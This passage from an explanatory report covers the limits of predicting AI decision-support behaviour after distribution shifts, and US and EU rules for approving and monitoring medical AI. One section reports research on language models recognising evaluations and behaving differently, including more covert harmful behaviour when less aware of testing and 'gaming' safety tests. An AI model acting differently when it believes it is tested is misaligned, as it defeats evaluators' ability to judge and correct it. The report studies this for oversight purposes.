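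A cannot help 100 patients out of 90, and capping the number at 90 changes the last figure to −0.89. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for this kind of shift is not always exact. With or without the cap, the hospital cannot predict which treatment the agent will recommend. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that only the rule for blood pressure has changed, while older patients differ from younger ones in many other ways that affect how they respond to treatment.

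### What narrows the range

Knowledge of causes can help a great deal. If no unrecorded factor, such as fitness, affected both blood pressure and recovery, we could use the 40 patients with high blood pressure to predict outcomes for the rest. A would then cure everyone and B would cure half, so an agent whose model included this fact would choose A. Bellot and colleagues show that the limits narrow even under the weaker assumption that there is no such factor among patients who share some recorded feature.

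Watching the agent in a different environment can also help. Suppose a new clinic will fix blood pressure at the high level and put everyone on a low-salt diet. At the original hospital, 35% of patients already match the clinic on both counts, and among them A works for 90% and B for 20%. The smallest gap in favour of A is

0.35 × (0.90 − 0.20) − 0.65 = −0.405.

Observers have also watched the agent at a second hospital, which puts everyone on the diet. There, 70% of patients match the clinic. With the same success rates, the smallest gap is

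0.70 × (0.90 − 0.20) − 0.30 = 0.19,

so observers can rule out B. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding a setting of this kind never widens the limits. But it has to share some of the new clinic's changes, and ten more hospitals just like the original would not have helped.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. This is another reason why a good record across varied conditions is better evidence than an equally good record on more cases of one kind. However, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that general agents are typically near-optimal only at the steps most critical to their tasks. A model that observers reconstruct from such an agent's behaviour can fit all of that behaviour and still be wrong about the world.

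### Whether real systems have a consistent model

The theorems require only that some set of causal rules accurately describes an agent's choices both before and after the shift. The agent need not contain anything that looks like those rules. Fitting a model to past choices does not establish that this requirement is met. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that observers may be able to assign beliefs and a goal even to an agent that acts at random.

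A better test is to model a system from some of its answers and check whether that model predicts the others. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. For each case, they inferred the language model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent.

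This supports the assumption for the best current systems, although one belief about a yes-or-no question is far simpler than a full causal model. The belief can also differ between runs. When Smolin and Wilder had two less capable models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce.

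In other experiments, some systems did not act on information they had. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a small open model moving through a simple maze. In three of its failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction but chose that direction anyway. Asking a system what it would do is therefore an imperfect substitute for watching it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' decisions in diagnostic tasks revealed information missing from their stated probabilities, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

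Bellot and colleagues calculate what happens when their assumptions hold only approximately. In the example with the second drug, the smallest possible gap in favour of A was −0.40. If the probabilities in the agent's model can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the smallest gap falls to −0.55. The agent might also pursue something that usually accompanies recovery, rather than recovery itself. If that goal is met in at least 90% of recoveries, the smallest gap is −0.64. If nobody knows how the goal is related to recovery, the smallest gap is −1, and the record is again useless for prediction.

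### Worst cases and typical cases

These limits cover every model that fits the record, however far-fetched, and Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of probabilities may be a weakness. Suppose that among the 60 patients nobody has observed with high blood pressure, every recovery rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely for each treatment, independently of the other. The chance that the agent's model favours A is then

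1 − (2/3)² / 2 ≈ 78%.

An observer could reasonably predict A, even though the theorem cannot rule out B. But the 78% comes from an assumption about unseen patients, and nothing in the record supports that assumption.

Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest that typical behaviour is more predictable than the worst case. When they fitted their method to two of the three areas, it predicted the strongest models' decisions in the third very accurately. These were ordinary cases, but the worst case matters more when an opponent is looking for inputs that make a system fail, or when one wrong recommendation could kill many people.

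### General-purpose models as advisers

A sepsis model answers one question, but people ask general-purpose language models about almost anything, including tasks that no test covered. Smolin and Wilder's success in an unfamiliar area gives some reason to expect that the best models will behave consistently, but a model can be consistent and still give wrong advice. Performance can also drop after small changes. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that mild visual changes sharply reduced the planning success of most of the systems it tested, which learn explicit models of simple simulated environments.

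New versions create a further problem, because a performance record describes only the version that produced it. The two internal models in the medical example could be successive versions of one product, with identical scores on every past case and opposite recommendations in the new conditions. As with the self-driving car that moved from winter to summer, the old record helps only if we have some reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Versions can differ considerably within months, the time in which Chinese models went from almost never recognising safety tests to nearly matching American ones, as Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*. A hospital that needs almost six months of labels to measure accuracy to within one point may not finish before the supplier replaces the model.

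Instead of inferring what an adviser would recommend in a new situation, anyone can describe the situation to it and read the answer. This works well for many tools, and it is a good reason to test unusual situations. But a capable model may be able to distinguish such a test from real use, so its answer might not match what it would recommend in practice.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and for each of the three closed-source developers, the newest model scored highest. Models also write, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that the rate at which its Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% during training. More recently, according to Chow, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario it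 had been given was probably fictional.

Suppose a model's choices may depend on whether it takes a situation to be real. By the first theorem, if the model recognised every test, observers would have no cases in which it took the situation to be real, and the smallest gap would be −1. If it took 30% of the tests to be real, and in those cases one option always succeeded and the other never did, the smallest gap would still be 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. The model would have to take more than half the tests to be real before observers could rule out even the option that always failed. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a related result, that different dispositions can produce identical behaviour in tests and that more data from the same kind of test does not separate them.

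A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes experiments in which reducing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and increasing that awareness reduced it. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic also found its models changed their behaviour in some scenarios when they recognised an evaluation. The effect may therefore be small in most tests and still matter in those meant to reveal dangerous behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment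 of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to have recognised the test.

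## Rules for approving and monitoring systems whose data will change

Regulators have to judge a decision-support system on existing cases, then rely on others to notice when the cases change. American and European rules for medical software both work this way, and both cover changes in the software more thoroughly than changes in the data.

### American rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes three main routes to market. The 510(k) route requires evidence that a device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that the FDA had cleared or authorised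 more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026.

The published summaries of these reviews often contain little information about the evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers every AI device cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Most of the summaries did not describe the study design, and most of those that did described studies using retrospective data. A hospital that does not know which patients a device was tested on cannot tell when its own patients no longer resemble them.

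Manufacturers generally lock an AI model once it is on the market, because changing it can require a new review. To make updates easier, the FDA introduced predetermined change control plans, through which it approves certain changes in advance. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* summarises the August 2025 guidance, under which a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their likely effects. A manufacturer that follows the plan does not need a new submission, but it cannot add a new intended use or let the model learn without limits.

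Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has had such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of people without it that it clears). No patient could be in both the training and test data, and the developers also compared the two versions in subgroups.

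These conditions protect patients from a bad update, but noticing that an unchanged device has become less accurate requires monitoring. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that in 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that discusses plans for detecting data drift. Few devices seem to have had such plans before then. Dolin and colleagues cite an October 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have had plans they did not publish. Nobody appears to have published a newer figure.

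The FDA also collects adverse event reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined its reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found many of them incomplete, vague or inaccurate. A more basic problem is that a gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event, as Afdideh and colleagues point out. If a system's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, each new error looks like the old ones. The figures for the cleared devices, 5.2% with reported adverse events and 5.8% recalled, are therefore only mildly reassuring.

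### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and some software used in hiring, lending and the courts. It does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a European equivalent of Maven. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life. The manufacturer must state the accuracy in the instructions.
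- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, disregard its advice and stop it.
- Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to appoint competent overseers. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities.
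- Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
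| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses, such as hiring and lending |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

In practice, the monitoring duty in Article 72 will probably start on the same dates as the postponed chapter. Article 72 is outside that chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define these are postponed.

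Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that sells one copy of a tool in July 2028 can keep selling that tool without meeting the new requirements, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2030. A change in the patients does not end the exemption, even if it halves the tool's accuracy, but retraining the tool for the new patients might. The rule could therefore discourage updates that patients need, although manufacturers must still monitor their products under medical device law.

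Current device law has a similar problem. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the cost of a new assessment often leads manufacturers to sell models that never change. The AI Act already allows changes that the manufacturer defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. The proposed reform would add change control plans to device law. Like the American plans, they would cover only changes that the manufacturer could foresee, so they would be least useful for a new disease.

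The 2028 date may also matter less for medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing them from most of the AI Act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both sets of rules, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee still wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

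Afdideh and colleagues criticise both the American and European rules for not specifying which measurements should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version, or what level of performance is unacceptable.

### Approval by random sampling

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, proposed a stricter form of approval while the AI Act was still a draft. They complained that the draft demanded a huge amount of documentation but set no testable level of quality. Under their proposal, approval has three parts:

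1. The manufacturer defines the intended distribution of cases, by describing how someone could draw a random case from it. The description covers such things as the equipment, the region and the people.
2. A risk analysis sets the minimum performance.
3. Testers draw new cases at random from that distribution and check whether the system meets the minimum.

The cases must be new because a manufacturer could tune its system, even unintentionally, to a fixed test set.

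Suppose a tool warns which emergency patients with chest infections will need intensive care within a day. The manufacturer defines the distribution as adults who come to three named hospitals with such an infection. The tool must detect at least 80% of those who deteriorate. Testers draw 2,000 patients at random, of whom 200 deteriorate, and the tool flagged 170 of them. Its sensitivity is 85%, with a margin of error of 4.9 percentage points. The tool passes because even the lower end of that range is just above 80%.

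Specifying a distribution is far more informative than promising "appropriate" accuracy. But Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) object in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that it does not establish that future cases will follow that distribution. They make the point about chatbots, where what users type depends partly on what the chatbot has just told them, and nobody can randomly sample conversations that have not yet happened. They accept that a more limited workflow may justify a claim about the distribution if someone explains why the test cases represent the future ones.

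Nessler and colleagues would agree with part of this. They compare an AI system to a knife tested on vegetables in European home kitchens, and say that the knife's failure rate would probably differ in a commercial kitchen or in China. Their guarantee applies only to the distribution they define. The objection is that hospitals cannot choose to stay inside that distribution. Even if the three hospitals keep using the tool exactly as approved, a new virus can change what a chest infection does to their patients.

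Defining the distribution still helps because it gives staff something to compare new cases with. If the approval specifies one type of blood test and the laboratory switches to another, the hospital knows the old figure may no longer apply. Mukundan and colleagues would go further and require a "Validity Case", a document that links each claim about a system to its evidence and sets out what must happen if the evidence no longer supports the claim. The hospital might have to restrict the tool's use, gather more evidence or reconsider past decisions. A regulator could combine the two proposals by making approval depend on a new random sample after certain events, such as a change of equipment or an epidemic. The approval would then have a defined end, but someone would have to notice the event, and the tool would have no valid figure until the new test was complete.

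### Continuous assurance

Advocates of continuous assurance want hospitals to collect evidence all the time, much as the proposal for continuous certification would require of armed forces. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, suggest a review if the AUROC falls by more than 5% or the calibration slope changes by more than 20%. Alerts would have three levels: yellow to investigate, orange to recalibrate and red to return to the previous version.

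Numerical limits fill the gap that Afdideh and colleagues identified, and the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed show why it helps to have several. System A's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.78, a drop of just under 5%, so a 5% limit on AUROC would not have flagged its decline. Its calibration slope fell by about 30%, which would have prompted a review.

Al-Horani and Tadesse also set limits for the population stability index, which measures how far the mix of inputs has moved. For each kind of case, the hospital subtracts the old share from the new share and multiplies the difference by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. The index is the sum of these results. Under the limits, the hospital should investigate if the index is above 0.1 and retrain the system if it is above 0.2.

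In the earlier example of routine and unusual cases, the index reaches 0.2 when unusual cases rise from 10% to about 27% of the total:

(0.27 − 0.10) × ln(0.27 / 0.10) + (0.73 − 0.90) × ln(0.73 / 0.90) ≈ 0.20.

By then the error rate has doubled, from 4.8% to 9.6%. In a pure concept shift, the index would stay at zero. Al-Horani and Tadesse say that each institution must adjust the limits to its own patients and tolerance of risk, which requires knowing how accuracy changes with the index.

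Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested whether continuous monitoring is practical. They installed a monitoring platform at two British hospital groups and ran two commercial AI products on old chest X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. Each hospital processed its own images and shared only summary results. The platform monitored three things:

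- Inputs. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site as unusual. About 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient.
- Outputs. It checked whether the odds of the AI reporting each finding, such as an enlarged aorta, had doubled or halved after allowing for age and sex. Most findings were stable, with four signals across the two products. Some of these may be due to chance, because the researchers ran many tests without correcting for their number.
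- Agreement. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's results for 180 X-rays each over three months. Agreement was steady at the first site. At the second, the fitted model implies that it rose from about 70% to 83%.

Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average, so the technology worked. But the study did not measure whether the AI was right. The readers at the second site may have learned to trust good results, or they may have stopped checking. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is correct. The second site's readers were also junior doctors who did the reviews alongside their normal duties, while the radiographers at the first site had dedicated time.

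The study also lost the second site's records of inputs and outputs, because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the researchers tried to extract them after that. A hospital with the same arrangement could receive an alarm about a decline that began two months earlier and no longer have the records needed to investigate how it began. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform, and the study did not evaluate the platform's costs or staffing.

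Detecting a drop in accuracy from 95% to 90% takes about 150 labelled cases, as calculated earlier. If a radiologist needs five minutes to label each X-ray, monthly checks take 150 hours a year. A hospital with 20 such tools would need 3,000 hours a year, or nearly two full-time jobs, not counting the time needed to investigate alarms.

Ten hospitals with the same tool could share the work, each labeling only 15 X-rays per month to reach 150. But pooling the results can make a failure at one hospital harder to detect. If a new scanner lowers accuracy at one hospital from 95% to 81%, the average across all ten falls only to 93.6%. Detecting that drop in the average takes about 1,600 labels, compared with 25 at the affected hospital alone. A shared system therefore needs to track each hospital's results separately as well as combining them.

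### An approved tool meets a new virus

One of the three hospitals now uses the emergency tool from the earlier example. Every day, 100 patients arrive with chest infections and ten of them deteriorate. The tool flags about 20 patients, including an average of 8.5 of the ten who deteriorate.

A new virus begins to spread, and some patients deteriorate without the fast pulse and abnormal blood counts that the tool relies on. The tool then detects only half of the patients who will need intensive care, so it misses five a day instead of one or two. The number of daily alerts falls from about 20 to 16 or 17, which is within the normal variation. Michigan's nurses noticed in 2020 that they had too many alerts, but this small drop gives nobody a reason to complain.

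The evidence exists, but different people hold different parts of it:

| Who | What they see | What they do not see |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctors | The tool's alerts | Most of the later outcomes |
| Intensive care staff | More unexpected arrivals | Whether the tool flagged them |
| Manufacturer | Data that the hospital sends | Anything the hospital has not sent |
| Regulator | Incidents that someone blames on the tool | A general rise in missed cases |

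An input monitor would probably not help much. Afdideh and colleagues tested one on patients from two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, it detected every change of hospital and raised no false alarms. But it measures only changes in the inputs, and here many patients look like those who used to recover.

The hospital needs to link its intensive care records to the tool's scores. Suppose it runs a check after every 20 patients who deteriorate, which takes two days' worth of arrivals, and raises an alarm if the tool missed eight or more of them. At the original sensitivity of 85%, each check has a 0.6% chance of a false alarm, which works out to about one a year. If sensitivity fell to 50%, each check would have an 87% chance of raising the alarm. Since each outcome takes up to a day to arrive, the hospital would probably know about such a drop by Thursday.

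The hospital then has to decide who can suspend the tool. Under the AI Act, an individual doctor could ignore the tool, but the hospital would have to suspend it if its use might present a serious risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends that institutions decide in advance who reviews alerts, how quickly they must respond and what happens when a system is down. The hospital could let the senior doctor on duty pause the tool immediately but require a committee's approval to restart it.

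If the hospital turns the tool off, it loses the alerts for five of the ten patients who will deteriorate. But the greater danger may be that doctors send home patients the tool has not flagged. The hospital could keep the alerts and tell staff that the absence of one is no longer evidence that a patient is safe. It should turn the tool off completely if staff could find more of the deteriorating patients another way in the time they spend on alerts.

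Either way, doctors would also have to assess the patients without alerts. At ten minutes each, examining all 100 patients would take about 17 hours a day, compared with just over three hours for the 20 the tool used to flag. If the hospital cut staff when it introduced the tool, it may not have those hours. The fallback must also use different evidence from the tool. An older paper chart based on pulse and temperature would miss many of the patients the tool misses, whereas repeated oxygen measurements might detect them if the virus lowers oxygen levels early.

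The red alert that Al-Horani and Tadesse propose would be of little use, because returning to the previous version of the tool can undo a bad update but not a change in the disease, and that version was trained on patients from even earlier. Retraining would take time, because the developers would first have to collect enough cases to train the new version. Another approval test, with 200 other deteriorating patients, would then take 20 days at this hospital. A change control plan that covered this kind of retraining could avoid a new submission, but the developers would still have to wait for the cases. Testing the new version on the original 2,000 patients would be quick, but none of them had the virus.

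Afdideh and colleagues' framework covers this situation. If the new version is unsafe and the version in use is also failing, the software rejects the new one and raises an alarm about the one in use. The hospital then knows that it has no acceptable model, and patients depend on the fallback from then on.

### Oversight by someone who cannot assess the system

Human oversight is supposed to provide protection that does not depend on the model, but it may not. Suppose a system's yes-or-no advice is right 81.2% of the time, as in the earlier example after the shift. An overseer who always accepts the advice leaves the accuracy unchanged. One who overrides a random tenth of it corrects some mistakes but rejects more advice that was right, so the accuracy falls to about 75%.

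An overseer improves accuracy only if they override more wrong recommendations than right ones. After the shift, right recommendations are 4.3 times as common as wrong ones (81.2 / 18.8), so the overseer must be more than 4.3 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. Before the shift, when the system was right 95.2% of the time, they had to be about 20 times as likely. These ratios treat both kinds of error as equally serious. If a missed patient matters more than an unnecessary examination, an overseer who is less able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones can still do some good.

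The experiments on human judgement give little reason to assume that overseers have this ability, especially when they get no feedback. The AI Act partly accounts for this by requiring overseers to be competent and aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. But a doctor can be competent in medicine without knowing how a tool performs on a new disease. Under the July 2026 amendment, the Act's general duty to support employees' understanding of AI does not require employers to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

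In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from medical device regulation if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. If they can do so only in theory, the exemption removes regulatory oversight without providing an effective professional check in its place.

Oversight can still help when the overseer has information that the system lacks, such as news of an epidemic or a run of patients whom the tool should have flagged. Someone with the authority to stop the tool is also valuable, even if that person cannot judge individual recommendations. But a doctor who treats a tenth of the emergency patients would need 20 days to see as many deteriorating patients as the whole hospital sees in two. In the first week, requiring a doctor to approve each recommendation would therefore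 protect patients less than requiring the hospital to count missed cases and report the number to someone who can pause the tool.
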